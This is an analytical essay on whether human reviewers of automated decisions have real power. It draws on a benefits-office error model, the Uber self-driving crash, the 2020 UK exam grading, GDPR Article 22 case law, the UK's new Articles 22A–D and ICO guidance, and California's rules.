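The argument is strongest when the person has the same information as the machine, less time, and no independent way to tell a good answer from a bad one. It is weaker when any of these conditions fails. A clerk who telephones a claimant may learn something that isn't in the records. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. A clerk who would make many mistakes calculating entitlements by hand can still see that a letter awards child benefit to a household without children. So a person can usefully monitor a system that is more accurate than they are, as long as they make different mistakes.

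A reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if they correct more decisions than they spoil, that is, if e·d·a is greater than (1 − e)·w. This condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. The clerk with full power meets it at first, correcting 180 wrong decisions and spoiling about 49 right ones. Suppose the provider then improves the system until it makes only 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the clerk works as before. The clerk now corrects 30 errors and spoils about 50 right decisions, so about 70 wrong letters go out instead of the 50 that would go out without a review.

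This calculation favors the clerk by keeping d at 0.6, even though the NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. A reviewer therefore needs authority to change decisions in order to correct them, but having it doesn't guarantee that the review will help.

### Advice without control over the results

On a much larger scale, the 2020 dispute over exam grades in the United Kingdom raised the question of whether people had the power to change an automated decision. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, so schools submitted the grades they thought their students would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, then used a statistical model to adjust the grades based on each school's past results and other data.

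A-level exams largely determine university places. According to Ofqual's figures, the adjustment lowered 39.1 percent of the A-level grades that schools had submitted, mostly by one grade (Schools Week, 2020). Only 2.2 percent went up by one grade, according to JCQ (2020), the body that represents the exam boards.

The EDPS uses the case to illustrate human oversight without authority, and states that Ofqual's External Advisory Group "had no power to alter the algorithm's application". Official records only partly support this. According to Ofqual's *Minutes Emergency Board Meeting* (2020), on 13 May the board delegated final decisions about the model's operation to one of Ofqual's executive directors, "in discussion with" the advisory group's chair, who also sat on the board. On 3 June, the board adopted a statistical approach after hearing that the group supported it, according to Ofqual's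 minutes for that day.

The group seems to have had some influence over the design, and its chair had more. But the minutes record no decision-making power for the group itself, and advising on a model is different from reviewing its results. A member who thought a particular student's grade was wrong had no evident way to change it.

Hardly anyone else could correct individual grades before they went out. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading across the UK, found that the regulators had done extensive checks, but mostly on aggregate results. There was little human review of individual results before students received them because the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems.

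Appeals had limits too. In June, Ofqual's board agreed to draft proposals for appeals from schools whose intake had changed so much that their past results were a poor guide. If an appeal succeeded, the exam board would run the model again with an adjustment, which could change the school's results, but a person still wouldn't assess the students.

The EDPS also describes the damage somewhat inaccurately. It says about 40 percent of students received lower grades, but the official figure is the share of A-level grades that were lowered. Since students usually take several subjects, the share with at least one lowered grade may well have been higher. The EDPS adds that disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that many people believed this, but that the regulators' own analyses found no widening of the gaps between groups.

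Ofqual had the authority to correct the grades, while an advisory group could have done so only by persuading Ofqual. On 17 August, after a public outcry, Ofqual announced that students would receive the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one, as its *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020) records. GCSE students, who take their exams at about 16, got their results under the new rule three days later. The change helped students whom the model had marked down but left in place any grade that was too high.

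### Reporting and deterrence

The advisory group's role suggests another defence of oversight by people who can't change a decision. They may notice a pattern and report it, so that later decisions are better.

Suppose one faulty rule causes 100 of the benefits office's 300 errors, spread evenly over the year. The clerk can't change any letters, but notices the pattern and reports it, and the provider fixes the rule at the end of March. The rule has caused 25 wrong letters by then, and the fix prevents the other 75, so the year's total falls from 300 errors to 225.

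This is a real benefit, and it comes from lowering e. It doesn't help the 25 people who have already received wrong letters unless the office reopens their cases. It also requires somebody who has the power to change the system to act on the report.

Uber's test operators had a reporting role of this kind. They could use a tablet to tag unusual events and odd behaviour by the car for later attention. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times, so the knowledge needed to correct the software existed within the company. But Uber did not make the software allow for such pedestrians until after the crash. In the company's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

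Reporting also requires freedom to speak. The Royal Statistical Society was concerned that Ofqual's advisory group had too few independent members and suggested two of its fellows. But it objected to the confidentiality agreement they would have had to sign, fearing that it would stop them from commenting on the chosen model for years. In a public reply, Ofqual (2020) called this a misreading and said that members could comment on any information once it was published. But Ofqual published the model's details on the day students received their results. So even if Ofqual was right about the agreement, a member could not have used those details to warn the public before the first grades went out.

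A watcher might also prevent abuse by being there. About five months before the crash, Uber decided to have one operator in each car instead of two. The NTSB describes the second operator as another pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. It seems plausible that a colleague in the next seat would have discouraged the driver from watching television, although this is the investigators' judgment and not the result of an experiment.

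An observer's presence can deter people, but a program that misreads a claimant's income will misread it just as often with a clerk watching. The clerk's presence might discourage a manager from introducing an unlawful rule, but only if the manager believes the clerk would understand the rule and could report it to someone able to stop it.

A human presence can also make designers less careful. Uber's system held back emergency braking partly to give the operator time to take over. The company had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, mainly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. If an organisation drops an automatic safeguard because it relies on a person, e rises, and a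 person who can't change the result can't bring the errors back down.

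## When does EU data protection law treat a reviewed decision as fully automated?

A review by a clerk who can't change the decision gives a claimant little or no protection, and EU data protection law can treat that decision as if nobody had reviewed it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", but it is difficult to determine how much a person has to contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

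### What Article 22 restricts

The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Refusing somebody a benefit would almost certainly be significant enough.

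Article 22(1) of the GDPR is phrased as a right, but the CJEU interprets it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a significant decision entirely to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank might rely on a contract or on consent, while a benefits office would probably need a law.

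An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the CJEU held that they must include the same three rights. Under any of the exceptions, the organisation must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

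All these protections depend on the word "solely". Suppose two benefits offices run the same software. The first sends its letters automatically, under a law that allows this, so a claimant who disagrees with a letter can demand that a person with the power to intervene look at the case and hear their side. The second employs a clerk who presses "confirm" 40 times a day but has no power to intervene. If any human presence were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, the second office's claimants would lose these rights, although the software makes the same 300 errors a year. They would be worse off than if the office had openly automated its decisions.

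### The guidelines of 2018

In its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251, revised in February 2018), the Article 29 Working Party stated that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

The Working Party said human involvement counts only if the oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also wanted organisations to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of their data processing. In its example, a decision falls outside Article 22 because a person reviews an automated recommendation and takes other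 factors into account before deciding.

A clerk whose button does nothing clearly fails this test. A monitor who can only stop a decision seems to fail it too, since holding back a decision letter doesn't replace the decision with another. But a clerk who blocks a wrongful benefit cut has changed what the claimant receives, and the guidelines don't specify whether that is enough.

A decision can also count as fully automated when the nominal reviewer has full authority on paper, because the Working Party asked about actual influence. The legal category is therefore wider than trivial monitoring in the strict sense. Chiodo and colleagues write that the GDPR generally prohibits trivial monitoring and requires at least an endpoint action, in which the person's answer is the output. That is a fair description of the minimum, but an endpoint action isn't always enough, as the nominal reviewer's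 case shows.

### Authority, information and time

The guidelines leave much open about what makes a review meaningful, and they don't bind courts. Two national authorities have since tried to make the standard more practical.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) suggests four criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The first is whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome. In the AEPD's example, a report on a prisoner seeking parole includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. A prison officer can't change the prediction or the decision, and only enforces what the judge decides. The officer's involvement is therefore not meaningful, although the judge's might be.

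The second criterion is that the reviewer must be able to assess the decision. A reviewer of an automated diagnosis, for example, should be a health professional in the relevant specialty. The third is independence and diligence. An employer can undermine a reviewer's independence by limiting how many decisions they may dispute, by penalising them for disagreeing, or by spending so much on the system that nobody wants to question it.

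The fourth criterion is whether the reviewer has the means to do the work, including information, suitable software and time. The AEPD imagines someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which would mean reading about 21 pages a minute. The clerk in the benefits office, with 40 decisions in an eight-hour day, has 12 minutes for each, which is probably enough to read a simple claim but not to investigate a difficult one. A review is also useless if the decision takes effect before the reviewer can act. If a system wrongly stops a passenger from boarding, the flight may leave before anyone looks at the case.

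The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025. It issued the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated*. The draft covers the human reviewer, the technology and its design, the process, and governance, and the final version keeps a four-part framework.

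The draft takes "all the relevant data" to include data that the algorithm did not use. In one example, software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer can see that they had a dentist's appointment. In another, an address field is empty because the person has a protected address, and an algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from the gap. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that if reviewers are not free to decide whether such facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated.

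Pressure from an employer can also make reviewers' formal authority ineffective in practice. In another example, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers could approve any particular claim, but the instruction discourages them from using their own judgment.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts limits on a reviewer's discretion because reviewers have biases of their own and may struggle to weigh many factors at once. Asking a person for more information can also be intrusive. The authority stresses that its questions are not a checklist and that the circumstances of each case are decisive. This is sensible, but it gives organisations little certainty, since no fixed number of minutes per case would guarantee that a review counts.

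### A credit score as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a decision involving two organisations. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong.

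SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

That court asked the CJEU whether calculating such a score is itself a solely automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU answered that it is.

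On the first of the three conditions, the CJEU considered the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second condition, automated processing, was met because SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described the score as automatically produced in its question. On the third, the effect of the decision, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

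The CJEU also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal could count as a decision, the applicant would be unable to get an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank couldn't explain it either, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Chiodo and colleagues go further than the CJEU did when they write that the courts found SCHUFA had violated the GDPR by adopting a trivial monitoring setup, with the banks as the human in the loop.

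The CJEU interpreted Article 22 and returned the case to the Wiesbaden court without finding a breach. A solely automated decision can be lawful if national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and the Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether a provision of German data protection law did so. The CJEU noted that SCHUFA would be in breach if that provision proved incompatible with EU law, but did not decide whether it was.

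The court didn't rule on trivial monitoring either. It treated SCHUFA's calculation as a decision in its own right, and nobody had suggested that a person took part in that calculation. The court never examined what the banks' employees could change, how they reviewed applications or whether they had come to follow the score without question. The banks' reliance on the score mattered because it showed how strongly the score affected applicants. The court didn't decide whether the banks' own refusals were solely automated.

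The judgment also doesn't mention the fixed cut-off that Chiodo and colleagues attribute to the banks, and the phrase "almost all cases" is consistent with a loan officer sometimes disagreeing with the score. The Working Party had already taken the position that a token human might not be enough more than five years before the 2023 judgment, in guidelines that Chiodo and colleagues cite.

The SCHUFA judgment reaches further in one respect than Chiodo and colleagues' reading suggests. Suppose a loan officer has full authority to approve anyone and occasionally approves an applicant with a poor score. The officer is not a trivial monitor, but the score can still be a solely automated decision if the bank draws on it strongly enough. Giving the officer more authority would therefore not in itself solve SCHUFA's problem. The questions that Chiodo and colleagues propose asking during the process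 might solve it if the answers actually affected the score, because a person would then be involved in calculating it.

The CJEU did not define "strongly". A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog observes that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders use it. So it seems the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it heavily and only information when another gives it little weight. A scoring company may then need to know how its customers use its scores to determine its own legal duties.

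The judgment concerns credit agencies, and its reasoning may not fully apply to every score. But if the benefits office bought fraud scores from another company, that company would be unwise to assume that the clerk's review exempted it from Article 22.

### Uber's two reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers more directly on 4 April 2023. Four drivers had lost access to Uber's app after the company accused them of fraud. They argued that software had made the decisions, while Uber said that people had made them.

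According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber described a two-stage process. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision, following internal protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court had ruled that this was "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*. The court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before deactivating an account.

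On paper, this was much more than trivial monitoring, because if both employees had to agree to close a driver's account, either could apparently have kept it open.

The appeal court nevertheless ruled that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. The court described the reviews as "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barrister Turner (2023). According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court also lacked examples or figures showing that the risk team in Kraków had spoken to drivers after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

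The court ruled differently for the remaining driver. Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which the court considered enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

The ruling was mostly about proof. Uber lost because it described a review procedure without showing what the procedure had contributed. This fits the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance. The court did not establish that the reviewers lacked the power to reject the software's findings, and they may have examined some cases carefully.

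An interview is an imperfect sign that the reviewer influenced the decision. A reviewer can reach an independent judgment from trip records without speaking to the driver, or can interview the driver after making up their mind. Still, the driver's explanation is information the software didn't have, so asking for it gives the reviewer at least one way to reach a different result.

The classification also determined which drivers had a right to information about the algorithm's logic. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note on this ruling and two linked ones, explains that the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. The three drivers with symbolic reviews therefore had the right, while the driver who had an interview did not. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020, because an algorithm can play a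 crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

The Amsterdam District Court later found that Uber had not complied with the order to give two drivers an explanation. It imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the case.

### Is Article 22 enforced?

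Critics often say that Article 22 has little effect in practice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes the researchers Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert, who wrote in 2023 that "scarce precedents" made it harder to determine what meaningful involvement is. Many people are also unaware of their right to human intervention, including nearly two in five Dutch residents in a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

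PPC Land argues that Article 22 of the GDPR is now being enforced. Austria's authority ruled against automated credit scoring indicators in September 2025, and a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations two months later. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

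The largest case came the same month, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million. It found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers adequately. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

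This enforcement is substantial, but it doesn't settle what counts as a token review. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this, maintaining that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a Reuters report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. If Uber can show on appeal that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, the judges may have to consider whether those reviews were meaningful.

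A few large penalties also do not necessarily mean that enforcement is routine. PPC Land cites figures showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03 percent of its data protection cases from 2018 to 2023. By May 2026, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 percent of the total value of GDPR fines announced across Europe. Neither figure is specific to Article 22.

Token review is probably harder to police than full automation. A driver who receives a deactivation notice can't tell whether two employees studied the case or clicked through it in seconds, and the company holds most of the evidence. Drivers' organisations have therefore taken on some of the policing themselves. In a further collective claim, WIE International alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides.

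### The proposed amendment

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. According to PPC Land, it would also state that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

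That addition matters most for contracts. At present, a bank that could easily have an employee decide a loan application may struggle to show that automation is "necessary" for the contract. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could decide would no longer count against the bank.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticises the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would be more than a clarification, because it would make one of the grounds for automation easier to use. One could still reply to EDRi that the current wording already allows automation on the same grounds, and that the CJEU's reading of it as a prohibition has not stopped companies from automating.

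The proposed amendment to Article 22 had not become law by late August 2026, when PPC Land still described it as a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) was ready for national delegations to discuss in February. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records that the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, adopted its opinion on 18 March. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a sister proposal about AI on 7 May, but the two proposals had by then "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The existing article therefore appears to remain in force in the EU in December 2026, although the UK has replaced its own version.

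The amendment could reduce the incentive to employ a clerk who only appears to make the decision, since more organisations could automate openly and offer human intervention afterwards. Some incentive would remain, because an organisation that automates openly must still explain its system and provide a person who can reconsider the result. An organisation could try to avoid both duties by claiming that a clerk had already made the decision.

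## How do UK and Californian rules define real human involvement?

The UK has made a change much like the one the European Commission proposes. Since February 2026, most organisations there may openly automate significant decisions if they give people certain safeguards. The new law uses the term "meaningful human involvement" for the opposite of automation but doesn't define it. California's privacy regulator has written a definition of human involvement with three conditions.

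### From a ban to permission with safeguards

When the UK left the EU, it kept its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026).

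Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The article gives no other guidance on what "meaningful" requires.

Article 22B keeps two restrictions. An organisation can't automate a significant decision that uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, unless the person explicitly consents or the organisation meets strict conditions about contracts, legal authority and the public interest. It also can't automate a significant decision if its legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law approves in advance. In place of the general ban, Article 22C requires an organisation that automates a significant decision to tell the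 person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. A benefits office could therefore openly automate decisions on claims that rely on income records, but the old kind of restriction would still apply to disability claims decided from medical records.

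Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, stating that certain cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. The Secretary of State could use this power to rule that review by a clerk who can only press "confirm" is not enough, or that it is.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains parallel rules for law enforcement, except that police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may not know about this, so a great deal depends on what the reviewer can do.

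Article 22C, by contrast, provides only for "human intervention", without the word "meaningful". A literal reading might allow an office to answer a complaint by sending it to another clerk who has no power to change the decision. A court would probably reject that reading, because a right to contest a decision is of little use if nobody can change it.

### What a token reviewer is still worth

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by LOTI, a London local-government technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also provide it as a safeguard. An organisation can use token review to claim that a decision is not solely automated and so avoid having to provide the safeguard.

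Under the old law, an organisation with no applicable exception needed a person in the process to make the decision lawful. Now it usually doesn't need one, so the main legal reason to use a token reviewer is to avoid the safeguards.

The benefits office example shows how the incentive changes. Having a clerk spend 12 minutes on each of 10,000 claims takes 2,000 hours a year. Pressing "confirm" after ten seconds takes about 28 hours. Suppose the office automated openly and 500 claimants contested their letters. At an hour per case, reconsidering them would take 500 hours, not counting the notices.

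If careful review was the only lawful option under the old law, pretending to review claims saved the office 1,972 hours. Now that open automation is allowed, pretending saves 472 hours compared with the lawful option that takes the fewest hours, so the office still has some incentive to pretend. The penalty may also be smaller, since an office caught today can argue that it was allowed to automate the decisions and only failed to provide safeguards.

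Open automation could be much better for claimants than a token review. Suppose again that the system wrongly refuses 200 people and wrongly pays 100. With a token review, all 300 errors remain. With open automation, if 120 of those refused contest the result and win, 180 errors remain, close to the 169 left by the careful clerk in the earlier example. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of open automation, because successful claimants have to wait for their money and people who were wrongly paid have no reason to complain.

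These figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on how many wrongly refused claimants come forward. The duty to inform matters so much because a claimant who believes a clerk has already considered the case has less reason to ask for a human.

An official who signs a decision for a public body must also have a proper basis for it. Huq argues that the duty to inquire, which the House of Lords set out in a 1976 dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, applies to decisions made with AI. An official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should then examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case.

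This would help some claimants who fall outside Article 22C, but the protection is modest. Courts largely let the public body decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An office could also investigate its software thoroughly and still give the clerk no way to correct a letter.

### The Commissioner's draft test

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. Its chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) fills in much of what Parliament left open. A reviewer should:

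- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have "discretion and authority to alter the decision";
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, because checking only a sample would leave the other decisions with no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

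Designing the system doesn't count as real human involvement, because the designer acts long before there is a particular person to decide about. Typing in the data doesn't count either if the system then makes the decision. This matches Chiodo and colleagues' distinction between a program's inputs and its queries.

In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late. A human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO considers meaningful involvement. In another example, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay for each shift. This decision is solely automated because no one reviews or adjusts it.

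The lateness example could be more demanding. Nothing in it suggests that the manager asked why the employee was late, whereas the Dutch authority's draft uses a similar case to show that a reviewer should look beyond the algorithm's data. Read literally, the ICO's last criterion covers only the data behind the decision, so a manager could satisfy it without learning about the dentist's appointment.

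The draft also does not count some automatic results as decisions by the system. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, software that rejects the others only applies a human's rule. That makes sense for payment cards, but a benefits office could similarly argue that its software only applies the eligibility rules. The argument should fail if the software has to evaluate a claimant's circumstances, and the ICO treats a system that profiles people to assess their entitlement as making a decision. It is less clear whether the argument fails when the software only applies a simple income limit.

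The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In a statement on the day the consultation closed, the ICO (2026) listed the code among its work for 2026/27. Neither the final guidance nor the code appears to have been published by early December, so organisations still have only a draft interpretation of a law already in force.

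### Hiring managers and "red" candidates

The ICO published a study of automated recruitment on the same day as the draft. It spoke with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy. The law firm Pannone Corporate gives the number as 37 in *Making automated decisions during recruitment*. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical.

Most employers in the study believed that they were using software to support decisions, not make them. The study's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains that the software scored candidates' applications and tests for "fit". Employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand.

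The ICO concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers also couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO doesn't say what share of employers fell short, so it could be anywhere from a bare majority to nearly all of them.

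In the ICO's case study, a manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

The manager is a nominal reviewer for the red candidates, since any of them could still go through, but may be making a real decision about the green ones on the same screen. The legal classification can therefore change from one applicant to the next.

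This pattern also means the manager reviews unsuitable candidates with green scores, and can correct those scores, but doesn't review suitable candidates with red scores, who have the most to gain from a review.

The ICO lets employers either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate or accept that the process is automated and provide the safeguards. For an employer with thousands of applicants, the second option may be more realistic. Some appear to automate openly already. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals in which 37 percent automated rejections entirely.

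The study makes it hard to trust what organisations report about themselves. In the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digitised data reported automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10 percent of large ones. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that true automation is rare because many systems retain some human involvement.

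But most of the employers in the recruitment study believed that about their own systems. Human involvement isn't always meaningful, so the true figure may be considerably higher. Another survey in the assessment has the same limitation. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 84 percent said they checked its outputs, but a manager who only glances at a red score might also count that as checking.

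The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations it believed were automating recruitment decisions, and they promised to improve, as National Technology News reports in *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. This was a milder outcome than the Dutch fine against Uber.

### What Parliament's committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, addressed the same problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions.

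The committee concluded that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough for "meaningful human involvement or intervention" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). This adds little about involvement, because Article 22A already contains the word "meaningful". The reference to intervention adds more, because it covers the person who reconsiders a decision after a complaint.

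According to Crick, the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. A clerk with only a "confirm" button could be informed and independent but would not have that power.

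The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for stronger UK GDPR rules against the misuse of automated decisions. It also recommends a new AI law with stricter duties for riskier systems, prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights, a ban on some uses, and an independent regulator. Organisations would have to disclose when and how they use AI that can significantly affect people.

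The committee found that UK law applies mainly when somebody puts a system to use, which leaves responsibility with the deployer. But the provider may have built a screen with no field for a different decision. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee would require everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system to carry out due diligence according to their role. This is the proposal most relevant to powerless reviewers, because a regulator could then ask the software company why the clerk can't correct a letter.

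None of this binds the government, whose response was due by 14 November. It had not responded when campaigners and researchers complained to the prime minister in the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the Open Rights Group published on 1 December.

### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency has put its test into binding regulations, which the state approved in September 2025. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

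Human involvement requires a person to meet three conditions. They must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse that output together with any other relevant information. They must have the authority to make or change the decision based on their analysis.

The rules on automated decisions apply to businesses that make decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They would not cover a government benefits office, but could cover a bank using similar software. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people before using it, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer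 with the authority to overturn the decision.

The incentive resembles the British one. A business whose employees meet the three conditions isn't using automated decision-making technology under these rules, so it avoids the duties attached to it. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, for instance by producing a score used as a key factor, which would have made a token reviewer less useful to businesses. The agency dropped that wording, so a lender that relies heavily on a credit score can stay outside the rules if a loan officer properly analyses each case. Under the EU's SCHUFA judgment, the score itself could count as a decision.

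California is clearer than the ICO about outside information. A manager who looked only at clocking-in data might fail the Californian test if the reason for the lateness was relevant and available. The ICO is clearer about timing and the need to review every decision.

### Power, use and the stop button

The tests differ in whether they state that a reviewer needs power, and in what the reviewer must do with it.

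| Test | Must the reviewer have power over the decision? | Must the reviewer use judgment? | Would a stop-only monitor pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22A of the UK GDPR | Not stated | Implied by "meaningful" | Unclear |
| ICO draft guidance | Yes, authority to alter it | Yes, in every case | Probably not, unless stopping settles the case |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Not stated in its reviewer test | Yes, independently of the output | Unclear |
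| Californian regulations | Yes, authority to make or change it | Yes, including other relevant information | Probably not, unless stopping settles the case |

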